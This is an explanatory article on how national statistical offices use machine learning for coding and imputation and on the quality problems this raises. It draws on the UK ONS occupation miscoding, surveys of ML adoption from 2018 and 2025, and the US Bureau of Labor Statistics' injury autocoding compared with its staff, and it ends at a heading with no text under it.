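# Machine learning at national statistical institutes: uses and quality problems

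## How official statistics are made and how their quality is judged

A national statistical institute (NSI), or national statistical office, is the public body that produces a country's official statistics, such as the census count and the unemployment rate. Much of its work is turning answers into categories. For example, a respondent to a labour force survey types "financial accountant, coal mine" as their job, or tells it to an interviewer. The office looks the words up in an index, assigns a four-digit occupation code, gives the person a weight, adds up the weights of everyone with the same code and publishes a table of employment by occupation.

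In the United Kingdom this lookup went wrong for about a year and a half before the NSI announced the problem. The errors began in January 2021, when the surveys moved to a new edition of the national occupation classification. The index for that edition has two entries for "accountant, financial, coal mine", one with the extra note "qualified", and they lead to codes in different parts of the classification. The surveys mishandled such notes. The Office for National Statistics (2022) reviewed all 412 detailed occupations and rated 209 of them "high impact", meaning that the fault could have affected more than half of the cases in each. Most people in those occupations probably still had the right code. The Office estimated that a correction would change the numbers in the broadest groups, such as professional occupations, by no more than 0.3%, because someone coded as the wrong kind of sales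 assistant is still in the right broad group.

The survey was therefore good enough for the headline labour market figures but unusable for a list of shortage occupations, which required the detailed occupation codes. Brian Bell wrote to the migration minister on behalf of the Migration Advisory Committee, which advises the British government on shortages of workers, that the committee did "not have any confidence in this data". According to the committee's *Construction and hospitality shortage review* (2023), it delayed the launch of its review and then chose to use the older classification.

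Private firms also publish statistics, often faster than national statistical institutes (NSIs) do. *Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2021), a handbook from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), attributes this speed partly to fewer constraints on quality and transparency. An NSI works under a statistics law that gives it both powers and duties, including a duty to protect the privacy of the people the data describe. NSIs also publish their sources and methods. The European Union's statistics law is Regulation 223/2009. Its first amendment, in 2015, strengthened the professional independence of statistical authorities and their access to administrative data, according to Statistics Poland's *Amendment of Regulation (EC) No 223/2009 on European statistics* (2026).

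Official statistics also need to be comparable over time. A company can drop a method when its results go wrong, but an NSI that did so would break a series that people use to compare this year with ten years ago. Classifications have to stay stable for the same reason, though a list of occupations that never changed would soon be out of date. The UK compromises by revising its occupational classification every ten years, according to the Office for National Statistics' *Standard Occupational Classification 2020 (SOC2020) revision consultation*. The miscoding of 2021 arose from one of these revisions.

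### From answers to a published table

Statistical offices around the world describe their production with a shared reference model, which began in 2008 as an adaptation of one from Statistics New Zealand. The current edition, UNECE's *Generic Statistical Business Process Model Version 5.2* (2025), divides the work into eight phases. Offices can repeat steps, skip them or run them in parallel, but for a survey the usual order is roughly this:

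1. **Collect.** The office draws a sample and gathers the answers, or receives files from a tax authority, a retailer or some other holder of data. It changes nothing in the data yet.
2. **Code.** It assigns a category from a standard classification to each free-text answer.
3. **Edit.** It checks the records against rules, which would flag a widowed six-year-old, for example, and corrects or removes the values that it judges to be wrong.
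4. **Impute.** It fills the gaps with estimated values and marks them as such.
5. **Weight.** It gives each record a weight, so that the sample represents the population, and adjusts the weights for people who did not respond.
6. **Aggregate.** It adds the weighted records up into totals, shares and averages.

The last two steps amount to a short formula. If wᵢ is the weight of person i, and yᵢ is 1 when that person has the occupation code in question and 0 otherwise, then the estimated number of people in the occupation is

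Ŷ = Σ wᵢ yᵢ

In a survey that reaches one person in 500, each respondent has a weight of about 500, so one wrong occupation code moves about 500 people to the wrong row of the table. This can greatly change the estimate for an occupation with a dozen respondents, but it hardly affects the estimates for large occupations.

UNECE added more mentions of machine learning to the 2025 edition, mostly in the steps for processing and analysing data, but kept the same phases and sub-steps. A model that assigns codes does the job a clerk or an index did before, at the same point in the process.

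### Coding and imputation before machine learning

The oldest way to code an answer is to have a clerk read it and look up the category. This was still common when UNECE ran machine learning trials in 2019 and 2020. According to UNECE's list of existing systems from those trials, Serbia's office coded industries in its labour force survey by hand, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had started from manual coding of workplace injuries, and people in Norway read each new company's description of its business and assigned the industry code.

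Answers that recur can be coded with a dictionary instead of by a clerk. Statistics Canada's *Guide to the Census of Population, 2021* describes the procedure. Software cleans up the text of each written answer and compares it with reference files, which subject experts built from real answers to past censuses. If it finds an exact match, it assigns the code in the file. Specially trained operators code the remaining answers. In 2021 the agency added a machine learning model between these two stages, so the operators saw only the answers for which neither the files nor the model had produced an acceptable code.

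Exact matching is hard to beat for accuracy on the answers it covers. UNECE puts the accuracy of the Canadian word-matching system above 95%, higher than that of human coders. Mexico's office reached a similar level by combining fixed rules with manual coding. The weakness of exact matching is that a dictionary has no code for a misspelling or a new job title that nobody has entered. The comparison with human coders also means that clerks' codes contain some errors, although offices routinely treat them as the truth.

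When a missing value has only one possible solution, a rule can supply it. For example, age can be calculated from date of birth. Statistics Canada uses such deterministic rules for systematic errors and for errors that subject experts can resolve in only one way. When several values are possible, its software finds the most similar respondent, called the donor or "nearest neighbour", and copies that respondent's value. The criteria for similarity depend on the variable being filled. If a household returned nothing, the agency first imputes whether the dwelling was occupied and how many people lived there. It then takes a few characteristics from administrative records, if available, and fills in the rest from a donor household.

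Regression is the other classic method. An office that lacks a firm's turnover for this month can fit an equation to the firms that did report, with last month's turnover as the predictor, and use it to estimate the missing value. Every imputed value then lies exactly on the fitted line, whereas real firms scatter around it. As a result, the average may be about right while the share of very small and very large firms is too low. Offices can partly correct this by adding random noise to the imputed values. Donor imputation largely avoids the problem because it uses values that were actually reported. Statistics Canada says that donor imputation has an advantage over many other techniques because it generally preserves the distribution of the data. Both methods assume that nonrespondents resemble respondents with the same known characteristics, and offices cannot confirm this from the data.

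Erman (2020) of Statistics Canada points out in *Why machine learning and what is its role* that statistical agencies have long used models to divide populations into strata for sampling, to impute and to estimate. According to Erman, the main changes have been in computing power, open-source software and the ability to work with text and images.

### Supervised learning and the confusion matrix

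Supervised learning means fitting a model to cases whose correct answers, called labels, are known, so that it can predict the answers for other cases. For occupation coding, an office might take 10,000 job descriptions that clerks have already coded. An algorithm uses them to fit a model that relates the words in the descriptions to the codes. The model can then predict a code for a description that no clerk has seen.

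The office fits the model on only part of the 10,000 cases, perhaps 8,000, and keeps the rest to test it. These are the training set and the test set. A model's accuracy on its training cases usually overstates how well it will do on new ones, because it can store peculiarities of the cases it was fitted to. When labelled cases are scarce, the office can use cross-validation, which means splitting them into, say, five parts and fitting the model five times, each time holding out a different part for testing.

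A confusion matrix sets the true categories of the test cases against the predicted ones. Here is one with invented numbers, for 1,000 test cases and the single question of whether a person is a nurse:

| | Predicted: nurse | Predicted: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **True: nurse** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **True: other** | 20 | 880 | 900 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity, which machine learning texts usually call recall, is the share of true members of the category that the model recognises. In the first row, it is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of non-members that the model correctly rejects. In the second row, it is 880 out of 900, or 97.8%. Overall accuracy is the share of all cases that the model predicts correctly, which is 960 out of 1,000, or 96%.

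A model can have high overall accuracy and still be useless for detecting a rare category. UNECE gives the example of a bank where 90% of transactions are honest. A model that classifies every transaction as honest is right 90% of the time, but its sensitivity for fraud is zero, so a statistical office that used it to count frauds would publish a count of zero.

### What counts as quality

European offices judge their output by the European Statistics Code of Practice. Its current edition dates from 2017, and the EU's statistical office still directed readers to that edition when the Code turned twenty, on the anniversary page Eurostat's *European Statistics Code of Practice* (2025). There are five dimensions of output quality:

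- **Relevance:** the statistics meet the needs of their users.
- **Accuracy and reliability:** the figures are close to the true values, and early releases are close to later revisions.
- **Timeliness and punctuality:** the figures come out soon after the period they describe, and on the announced date.
- **Coherence and comparability:** the figures agree with one another and allow comparison over time and between places.
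- **Accessibility and clarity:** users can find the figures and can understand how the office made them.

Puts and Daas (2021), of Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch NSI, examined the five quality dimensions in *Machine Learning from the Perspective of Official Statistic* to see where machine learning raises new problems. They set aside relevance and timeliness, arguing that an office judges these in the same way whatever method it uses. That is fair as a matter of definition, but it somewhat neglects practice, since offices try machine learning largely because they hope for more relevant and timely figures. They found difficulties in the other dimensions. It is hard to explain how a neural network reached its result, and a model can stop measuring a concept correctly when people start to use words differently. Offices have since written quality frameworks specifically for machine learning,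 but accuracy as the Code defines it remains the central test of a published number.

Statisticians split accuracy into two parts. Suppose that an office could repeat the whole process of producing an estimate many times. The bias is the difference between the average of all those estimates and the true value. The variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. The mean squared error combines the two:

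mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a small survey estimates a percentage with no bias and a standard error (the square root of the variance) of 2 percentage points. Its mean squared error is 0² + 2² = 4. An estimate from millions of web pages might have a standard error of only 0.1 points but a bias of 3. Its mean squared error is 3² + 0.1² = 9.01, more than twice as large, although it would look far more stable from month to month. More data of the same kind would reduce the 0.01 but not the 9. Puts and Daas likewise say that with the large volumes of data typical of machine learning, variance is usually not the major concern, and bias can enter at every step.

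How an office calculates these quantities depends on what it treats as random. Design-based inference treats only the selection of the sample as random. Because the office drew the sample, it knows each person's chance of selection and can calculate how much the estimate would vary across all possible samples, without assuming anything about how incomes or occupations arise. Model-based inference assumes a model of how the data arise and measures uncertainty under that model. It can produce estimates for a district with three respondents, or from transaction records that nobody sampled, but its margins of error are only as reliable as its assumptions. In practice, surveys mix the two, since every adjustment for non-response uses a model. A classifier adds another model, and although random sampling guards against an unbalanced selection of people, it does not correct the codes the classifier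 assigns to them.

### Accuracy for single cases and accuracy of the total

The term "mean squared error" has a second meaning in machine learning. Data scientists use it for the average squared difference between the predicted and the true value of each case, (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))², where f(xᵢ) is the model's prediction for case i. This measures how well the model predicts individual cases, while the mean squared error of a published figure measures how far the total or average is likely to be from the truth. If a model overstates half of all incomes by 10 and understates the other half by 10, its mean squared prediction error is 100, but the errors cancel and the average income is correct. If a model overstates every income by 3, its mean squared prediction error is 9, but the published average is 3 too high.

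The same applies to counts. The model in the table above misclassifies 40 of 1,000 cases, yet it correctly predicts a total of 100 nurses because the 20 it misses and the 20 it wrongly includes cancel out. Suppose the office improves the model so that it finds every nurse but still wrongly includes 20 other people. Sensitivity rises from 80% to 100%, specificity stays the same, and overall accuracy rises from 96% to 98%, but the predicted number of nurses is now 120, which is 20% too high. This kind of systematic error in a total or share is called misclassification bias.

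Errors that cancel in one table may not cancel in another. If the 20 nurses the first model missed all live in the north and the 20 people it wrongly coded as nurses all live in the south, the national figure is right but both regional figures are wrong. In 2022 the Office for National Statistics checked for something like this by comparing the workers in its high-impact occupations with all workers by age, sex, ethnicity and location. It found almost the same pattern (the regional shares differed by at most 0.2 percentage points) and concluded that there should be no overall bias. The comparison suggests that the workers exposed to the fault were similar to workers overall, but it does not show who actually received a wrong code. The Office had to recode the survey to find that out.

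## What surveys of statistical offices report about machine learning

In the first half of 2018, Germany's statistical office asked other offices how they were using machine learning, as a first step in working out where it could use the methods itself. *Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (Beck, Dumpert and Feuerhake, 2018) reports the replies project by project. Seven years later, a European project asked 29 institutions a different set of questions. The two surveys give a fair idea of what offices use machine learning for and what holds them back, but neither included a question about whether any published figure had become more accurate.

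### The German inventory of 2018

The German team sent a structured questionnaire to the 14 statistical offices of the German states and to 18 other German producers of statistics, such as the central bank. All 32 replied. Thirteen of the 14 state offices had no machine learning projects. Six of the other producers had 36 between them, but most were research, and only five were in regular operation. One of the five, at the national public health institute, detects outbreaks of infectious disease.

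Outside Germany, the team contacted 39 bodies: the national statistical offices of EU countries and their close neighbours, six offices further away, the EU's statistical office, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Twenty-one reported machine learning projects, 12 reported none, and six did not take part despite three reminders. To fill the gaps, the team searched offices' websites and used an existing collection of documentation on machine learning projects.

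These extra sources turned up projects that the questionnaire did not. The offices of Hungary, Ireland and Poland all answered that they had no machine learning projects, yet the final list includes four from them, one of which is an Irish system for coding household spending. Either those projects had lapsed or the people who filled in the questionnaire did not know about them.

The list has 136 projects at 30 organisations. Offices could name several tasks for one project. They named classification 78 times, imputation 22 times, and microdata linking, which means matching records about the same person or firm in different files, 15 times. Much of the classification was the kind of coding that offices already did with clerks and dictionaries, usually of job titles, industries and products.

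The most common method was the random forest, with 37 mentions. It fits many decision trees, each to a random part of the data, and combines their predictions by averaging or voting. Neural networks had 22 mentions, as did support vector machines, which find the boundary that best separates two categories. Other tree methods had 20. Nearest-neighbour methods, which offices had long used for imputation, had 12.

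Of the 136 projects, only 21 (15%) were in production, while 28 were in development, 61 were experiments and 26 were ideas. Three organisations had almost half of the projects, with 36 at Statistics Canada, 16 at Statistics Netherlands and 11 at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Of the 30 organisations, 12 had just one. Statistics Canada seems to have counted more things as projects than most did. It described 11 of its 36 entries as ideas, including a live chat feature for its website.

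The projects in production differ a great deal in how much a published figure depends on them:

- **Workplace injuries.** The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects hundreds of thousands of written accounts of injuries a year and gives each one six codes out of several thousand. It started to assign codes by model with the data for 2014. By 2018 the model assigned nearly two-thirds of them, so most of what the injury tables contain had come from its predictions.
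- **Crop yields.** Since 2015 Statistics Canada has estimated yields of the main field crops with a model that combines low-resolution satellite images, past farm surveys and data on weather and growing conditions. In this case the model's output is the published estimate.
- **Immigrants in the Canadian census.** In 2016 the agency took each immigrant's admission category from linked records instead of asking for it, and some people had no such record. Machine learning helped to choose which characteristics should count, and how heavily, when the agency's ordinary imputation software looked for a donor.
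- **Research spending in Luxembourg.** A combination of several models estimates how likely it is that a firm does its own research and development. If the firm's answer looks implausible, an analyst contacts the firm. A false alarm costs some time, but no prediction enters the statistics directly.

Each of these counts as one project among the 21, so the number of projects in production is a poor guide to how far official figures depend on machine learning. Latvia, for example, reported only one project, but it was a model used to produce the country's population count and key demographic indicators.

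Beck and colleagues printed the international replies almost unedited, so projects are counted inconsistently. One Romanian entry that used logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, has the status "Actually no ML; experiment", while a Latvian model of the same type counts as machine learning in production. Portugal entered the same European project three times, once for each method it tried. The OECD's only entry is a report on whether pricing algorithms help firms to collude, which has little to do with producing statistics. These inconsistencies don't change the broad pattern that most projects involve classification and most are experiments, but differences of two or three projects between offices are not meaningful.

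A separate list of German projects includes a failed attempt to predict which employees in the country's survey of earnings were foreigners. The survey did not record citizenship, so the office trained models on another survey that did. Foreigners were such a small group in the training data that every method reached its lowest error rate by classifying all of them as German. These basic models would have counted no foreigners, as in the example of the bank and its rare frauds. The office tried several techniques for unbalanced data, without convincing results.

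The team also asked all 29 divisions of the German office. Sixteen saw no relevant use for machine learning. The other 13 suggested 31 possible applications, 25 of which were only ideas. Almost all of the 13 thought they would need outside expertise to carry them out.

### The European survey of 2025

*WP4 Survey 1 Results* reports the later survey, which was run by AIML4OS (the One-Stop-Shop for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Official Statistics). This four-year project of 16 countries began in April 2024 and is building a shared platform of tools and guidance. The survey's short questionnaire went to institutions rather than project teams. Twenty-nine institutions answered, most of them European, with Canada among the exceptions.

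Twenty-six of the 29 institutions said that they used machine learning. The other three gave reasons including too few staff, no pressing need, doubts about whether opaque models suit statistics that others must be able to audit and reproduce, and work that was still exploratory, for example in automatic coding. The German inventory would have counted such exploratory work as a project. AIML4OS let each institution decide what "using" meant, and nine of the 26 users were neutral about its definition of machine learning, which meant that they had no formal definition of their own. The 26 therefore include offices that publish figures from models and others that may have little more than a trial.

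Ten of the 26 had rules or guidelines specific to machine learning, mostly on data protection and quality. Of the other 16, ten were discussing whether to introduce some and three had no plans to.

The institutions felt confident about statistics but much less so about engineering. Of the 26 that use machine learning, only six saw a need to improve their statistical and mathematical foundations, while 15 saw a need to improve in machine learning methods, 16 in data engineering and 23 in model deployment. Deployment, which specialists call MLOps, covers everything required to run a model in regular production: connecting it to existing systems, tracking versions, monitoring its performance and replacing it when it gets worse. The 23 institutions that saw a need to improve in deployment are 88% of those that use machine learning. The survey report gives the share as 79% in one place because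 that figure is based on all 29 institutions, including the three that do not use machine learning.

Only two institutions told AIML4OS that they were competent in monitoring models after deployment. However, AIML4OS put this question only to institutions that had rated their deployment skills as at least sufficient, so no more than three could have answered. Offices that rated themselves lower may still monitor their models.

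Most data science teams are small. Among the 24 institutions that gave a number, the median was 10 data scientists. Two institutions had none, while three had 100 or more, with the largest at 200, which raised the average to 29.

AIML4OS also asked how much various organisational problems limited the use of machine learning. The 26 users answered as follows:

| Obstacle | No limit | Slight | Moderate | Severe | Prevents use |
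|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 1 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| Lack of strategy | 3 | 8 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Internal stakeholders | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Lack of coordination | 8 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Unclear ownership | 8 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Resistance inside the organisation | 13 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Lack of frameworks | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Resistance outside the organisation | 17 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

Budget was the biggest limit on the use of machine learning, averaging 2.3 when answers are scored from 0 ("no limit") to 4 ("prevents use"). Lack of strategy comes second in the survey report, but on this scoring it ties with internal stakeholders at about 1.6, and more institutions called internal stakeholders a severe limit. Half of the institutions saw no resistance from their own staff. The worst technical problems were a shortage of people who can move a model into production and maintain it,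 weak tools for managing models, and a shortage of machine learning skills. Computing hardware and data quality were lesser problems.

The answers are best read as a ranking of complaints. Four of the 26 institutions ticked "prevents use" for budget, although all of them had just said that they used machine learning. The four presumably meant that a lack of money prevented further use.

Answers also differed by respondents' jobs. About half of the respondents were managers, 41% were statisticians or data scientists, and a few were software specialists. Managers said their institutions had some skill in managing data in the cloud, but hardly any statisticians did. The software specialists said their institutions had no skill in inferential statistics, which is very unlikely for a statistical office. AIML4OS itself suspects that people described their own knowledge rather than their institution's.

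### Whether use has grown

In 2018, 21 of the 33 bodies (64%) that answered the German team's international questions had machine learning projects. In the 2025 survey, 26 of 29 (90%) did. The two shares are hard to compare because an office with a single untested idea could count in 2018, and the groups of offices differ. For example, Finland, Latvia and Romania all had projects in 2018 but are not among the countries named in the later survey.

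The country lists support a weaker conclusion, that machine learning has reached some offices that did not have it before, at least by their own account. Ten offices that had reported no machine learning in 2018 took part again in 2025. Only three institutions in the later survey were non-users, so at least seven of the ten must have changed their answer. Excluding Hungary, Ireland and Poland, which had documented projects all along, at least four of the remaining seven did. The 2025 survey did not count projects, so it cannot show whether a larger share of them now gets into production.

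A second AIML4OS survey covers individual projects, allows several replies per institution and is meant to produce a public database. The project's online description of this work contained no results in March 2026.

A consultation supported by a United Nations data science hub in Brazil asked statistical offices in Latin America and the Caribbean similar questions every year from 2022 to 2025, which makes it a much better basis for a trend than two unrelated surveys. According to *Use of Big Data and Artificial Intelligence by NSOs in Latin America* (2026), a paper for a conference of official statisticians, the replies from 2022 and 2023 described mainly exploratory studies and pilots. Those from 2024 and 2025 described more use in official statistics, firmer plans, and growing use of machine learning and large language models. The summary gives no counts, and much of it concerns new data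 sources such as satellite images and mobile phone records, which an office can use without machine learning.

Individual offices report a similar shift. Statistics Spain had three entries in the 2018 inventory, two still at the planning stage and one in research. In *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning*, Barragán, Pérez-Bote and colleagues (2025) describe pilots and production experience at the same office. The aims include more accurate and timely figures, lower costs and less work for the people and firms that answer surveys.

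Africa and most of Asia are missing from all three surveys, and the offices that respond are probably more interested in machine learning than those that do not.

Obstacles are hard to compare over time because the surveys listed different ones. UNECE ran a short online questionnaire on the same subject in 2020, with a scale from 0 to 4, and found that coordination between internal stakeholders was the most serious organisational obstacle. Five years later budget ranked first, but it was not among the five organisational obstacles in UNECE's published results. The technical list also had no item for staff who can put a model into production. Offices may already have been short of money and of such staff in 2020.

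### Why pilots stall before production

The 2020 questionnaire was part of a machine learning project that UNECE's group for modernising official statistics started in March 2019 with about ten participants. By the time the project ended in December 2020, it had more than 120 members from 23 countries and 30 organisations, and they had completed 21 pilot studies, according to *ONS-UNECE Machine Learning 2021 Group*, published by the Data Science Campus of the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS). The Campus then took over the coordination. Its *How international collaboration is advancing machine learning in official statistics* reports that membership rose to 248 people from 33 countries during 2021 and that members carried out another 18 projects that year. Membership numbers show interest more than use, and by this stage one of the group's main subjects was how to move from a working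 model to regular production.

UNECE concluded from this work that many machine learning solutions end up "left on the shelf" after a successful experiment. It also quoted a 2019 figure from the technology news site VentureBeat that 87% of data science projects never reach production. The German inventory's 15% in production came from a snapshot that included projects nobody had started, and some of the experiments may have gone into production since, so it is not a success rate that can confirm VentureBeat's figure.

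UNECE describes six stages for adopting machine learning. An office establishes what the business area needs, checks whether machine learning is feasible, builds a small trial version, writes a business case, develops the full model and deploys it. The order is flexible, and much of the difficulty lies outside the modelling.

A data scientist may have a Python model that codes job titles well on a laptop, but the office's production system may not support Python. Someone then has to connect the two systems or rewrite the model in another language. Many algorithms use random numbers, and the same starting value can give different results in different languages, so it is hard to confirm that the rewritten model matches the original. New software and hardware also need security clearance, which can take a long time.

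The data can also change between the trial and production. A trial often uses a small extract, or artificial records if the real ones are confidential. In production the model needs a regular supply of real data, and the office may have to drop a useful source because it cannot count on receiving it every month. Some variables have a slightly different meaning in the production files, such as family income instead of household income. The accuracy measured in the trial may then no longer apply, so the office has to test the model again.

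A coding model changes the daily work of the clerks who did the coding, and they are likely to resist it if nobody consulted them early. The model also requires cooperation between subject experts, statisticians, data scientists and the IT department, who have different priorities and schedules. Once the model is running, the office often hands it to a team that did not build it. Without good documentation, that team cannot tell whether an odd result is an error.

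A model still costs money after deployment, because job titles and products change, and a model trained on old ones gets worse unless someone checks and retrains it. UNECE therefore advises offices to include monitoring and maintenance in the business case from the start, and to name the people responsible. The need for maintenance probably explains part of the 2025 results, since an office can often find money and a few enthusiasts for a pilot, but a production model needs a permanent budget and permanent staff. Piela, Luomaranta and Helmivuo (2023) write that many statistical institutes around the world have difficulty putting MLOps principles into practice.

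Switzerland shows how long the process can take. Its Federal Statistical Office published a data innovation strategy in November 2017 and ran five pilots, using machine learning, deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and statistical models for estimates about small areas. According to the office's *Data innovation strategy*, the first results were encouraging and automating data preparation looked especially promising, but the pilots needed fine-tuning before the office could use them fully in production. The German inventory of 2018 listed six Swiss projects. Only one was in production, a classification tree for modelling which people fail to answer a survey, and four were just beginning.

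Five years after launching its pilots, the office reviewed them in *Have innovative machine learning techniques boosted official statistical production in Switzerland?*, a paper for the 2023 World Statistics Congress. The projects ranged from recognising aerial images to checking data for implausible values. The paper calls the step from experiment to production "delicate" and proposes using the office's criteria for approving that step to answer the question in its title. An office that sets such criteria in advance can at least stop a pilot for a stated reason, rather than because the money ran out or the data scientist left. Some pilots should be stopped, such as the German attempt to predict citizenship, which did not produce a usable result and would only have spread the error if put into production.

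Approval is difficult because the office has to show that the model is at least as good as the method it would replace. UNECE found that its pilots commonly lacked a sound baseline for this comparison, because offices often did not know how accurate their existing method was or had never assessed it properly. The goal in many pilots was therefore to reproduce the existing method's results, and the models matched 40% to 85% of them.

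The percentage of records on which a model and the clerks agree is difficult to interpret. If they agree on 80 out of 100 job titles, the model may have miscoded all of the other 20, or the clerks may have miscoded 10 of them. The office can find out only by having experts code a set of records with special care and comparing both the model's codes and the clerks' codes with theirs. The teams that ran the successful pilots in UNECE's project considered such a set essential, but experts have to code it by hand, and an office that wanted a model to save staff time may be reluctant to use staff time this way.

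## Coding text answers into occupations, industries and products

Experts at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics have coded a set of records with this kind of care. The records come from the Bureau's annual Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses, in which employers describe injuries at work in a few short sentences. Measure (2017), in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, gives a typical answer. A worker with the job title "RN" was helping a patient into a wheelchair when the patient slipped, and the worker strained their lower back trying to catch her. The Bureau assigns this answer six codes, including 29-1141 for a registered nurse, 1233 for a strain and 7143 for overexertion in catching.

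### From a written answer to a code

Coding software first cleans the text, usually by putting it in lower case, removing punctuation and splitting it into words. It then turns the words into numbers. The Bureau's first model used a list with one position for every word in its training data. For each answer, the software entered a 1 in a position if the answer contained that word and a 0 if it did not. A word that was not in the training data had no position, so the model ignored it.

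Recording only single words loses their order. Oh (2024), in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*, gives the example of "a man fell on a car" and "a car fell on a man", which contain the same words but describe different accidents. The list therefore also had positions for pairs of neighbouring words, such as "man fell" and "car fell". To handle misspellings, it had positions for four-letter fragments. "Registerd" and "registered" do not match as whole words, but they share the fragments "regi", "egis", "gist", "iste" and "ster". Further positions recorded the employer's industry and state, and combinations of a job-title word with an industry, so that the model could distinguish a driver at a mine from a driver at a delivery firm.

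The model then calculates a score for every code in the classification. In multinomial logistic regression, the method the Bureau started with, the score of code k is

zₖ = bₖ + Σⱼ wₖⱼ xⱼ

where xⱼ is the 1 or 0 in position j of the list, wₖⱼ is a weight for how strongly that item points to code k, and bₖ is a constant for the code. A second formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

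pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σₘ exp(zₘ)

Suppose the scores are 4 for registered nurse, 2 for licensed practical nurse and 1 for nursing assistant, and all other codes score so low that they hardly matter. The probabilities are then about 84%, 11% and 4%. The software uses past cases to find weights that give a high probability to the codes that staff chose. It also penalizes large weights, which makes the model less likely to fit peculiarities of the training data.

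The office automatically accepts the top code if its probability is above a cut-off called the confidence threshold. The nurse's answer is coded automatically at a threshold of 80% but goes to a clerk at 90%.

### Choosing the confidence threshold

A higher threshold makes the automatic codes more accurate but leaves more work for clerks. Here is an example with invented numbers, for 1,000 test answers whose correct codes the office knows:

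| Probability of top code | Answers | Model correct | Clerk correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95% | 400 | 392 | 380 |
| 80% to 95% | 250 | 220 | 215 |
| 50% to 80% | 200 | 130 | 150 |
| Below 50% | 150 | 45 | 90 |

Clerks also do worse on the answers that the model finds hard, since many of these are vague. For each threshold, the office can add up the model's correct codes above it and the clerks' correct codes below it:

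| Threshold | Coded automatically | Accuracy of automatic codes | Accuracy of all codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks code everything | 0% | – | 83.5% |
| 95% | 40% | 98.0% | 84.7% |
| 80% | 65% | 94.2% | 85.2% |
| 50% | 85% | 87.3% | 83.2% |
| Model codes everything | 100% | 78.7% | 78.7% |

The strictest threshold gives the most accurate automatic codes, but the 80% threshold gives the most accurate file overall. Between 80% and 95% the model is slightly better than the clerks, so sending those answers to clerks takes staff time and makes the data slightly worse. Below 80% the clerks are better. The difference between the 95% and 80% thresholds is only five answers, so an office would need a larger test set to be sure which is more accurate. An office might still choose 50%, which spares clerks another 200 answers per 1,000 but results in 20 fewer correct codes.

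The Bureau of Labor Statistics sets its threshold in much this way. In *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, Measure describes trying every threshold from 0 to 100%, using the human code wherever the model's probability is below the threshold, and comparing the combined result with the experts' codes. The method relies on the probabilities being roughly right. For example, about 84% of the codes with a probability of 84% should be correct. Measure found that the probabilities were mostly right. Their accuracy can change when the answers change, so the Bureau also holds back a sample of cases to reassess the model.

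A threshold on probability applies equally to all answers, although some have much larger survey weights than others. Statistics Spain has tried a different rule for "social class", a health survey variable derived from the occupation code. As Barragán and colleagues explain, the office multiplies each person's weight by the estimated probability that the recorded value is wrong, and clerks check the cases with the highest products. A person with a weight of 1,000 and a 5% chance of error scores 50, while a person with a weight of 50 and a 40% chance of error scores 20. The first person scores higher, despite the lower chance of error, because a mistake there would put far more people in the wrong class in the survey's estimates.

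### How the Bureau of Labor Statistics compared its models with its staff

The Bureau began to study automatic coding in 2012. Manual coding took a lot of time, and staff in different regions coded the same kinds of cases differently.

To find out whether a model could do better, the Bureau drew a random sample of 1,000 cases from the 2011 survey and hid the original codes. Each case went to three coding experts in three different regions, who coded it from scratch without discussing it. On average, two experts agreed on only 70.4% of the codes. Experts in the national office then settled the disagreements, and dropped two cases from the occupation test because nobody could code them reliably. The human side of the comparison was the original code from 2011, which had already been through automatic consistency checks and review at state and national level. The models learned from about 1.3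 million other cases from 2011 to 2015. Measure reports these shares of correct codes:

| Code | Staff | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Nature of injury | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | – | 85.0% |

The event is how the injury happened, and the source is the object or substance that caused it. Nearly half of the event codes that the Bureau's staff assigned in 2011 were wrong, even after review. In most of these mistakes, the staff chose a code similar to the correct one. When Measure compared only the first two digits, staff accuracy for events rose to 82.1%. At that level, the logistic regression was slightly less accurate than the staff for events (81.4% against 82.1%) and sources (77.1% against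 78.7%). The neural network was more accurate than both on all six codes at either level of detail.

A model can be more accurate than the clerks whose codes it learned from. If different clerks make different mistakes on the same kind of answer, the most common code among thousands of similar cases will usually be right, and the model learns to assign that code. The model also learns any mistakes that most clerks share.

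Rare codes are much harder for both the neural network and the staff. Measure also scored each code by combining the share of its true cases that were found with the share of its assignments that were right, then averaged the scores with equal weight for rare and common codes. For occupations, the average was 56.0 out of 100 for the neural network and 46.4 for the staff. A table that lists every detailed occupation is therefore less reliable than one would expect from the 78.6%, whether the network or the staff did the coding.

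The comparison is strong, mainly because the experts never saw the codes they were judging. But the test cases came from the same years as the training cases, so the results don't show much about how well the model would code new kinds of injury. Kaplan (2021) mentions in *Note to Reviewer* that staff often phone employers for missing details, and a code that relied on a phone call could look wrong to an expert who had only the written account. Measure also tested individual codes, not the published totals, which can be biased even when a model makes fewer mistakes than the staff.

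The neural network did better because of how it processes text. It scans each word in short, overlapping runs of letters ("manag", "anage", "nager") and turns the word into 700 numbers. As a result, "nurse", "Nurses" and "RN" get similar numbers without anyone listing them as synonyms. A second part of the network processes the words in order, forwards and backwards, to take account of context. One network assigns all six codes, so what it learns about injuries from one code can help with another. Measure found that the network made 24% fewer errors than the logistic regression and 39% fewer than the staff.

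When an answer fits two codes, even a better model cannot determine which one is correct. For example, one employer gave a worker's occupation as "firefighter/paramedic", but the classification has separate codes for the two jobs. Measure concludes that only changing the questions or the classification would solve this problem.

### How much of the injury survey the model codes

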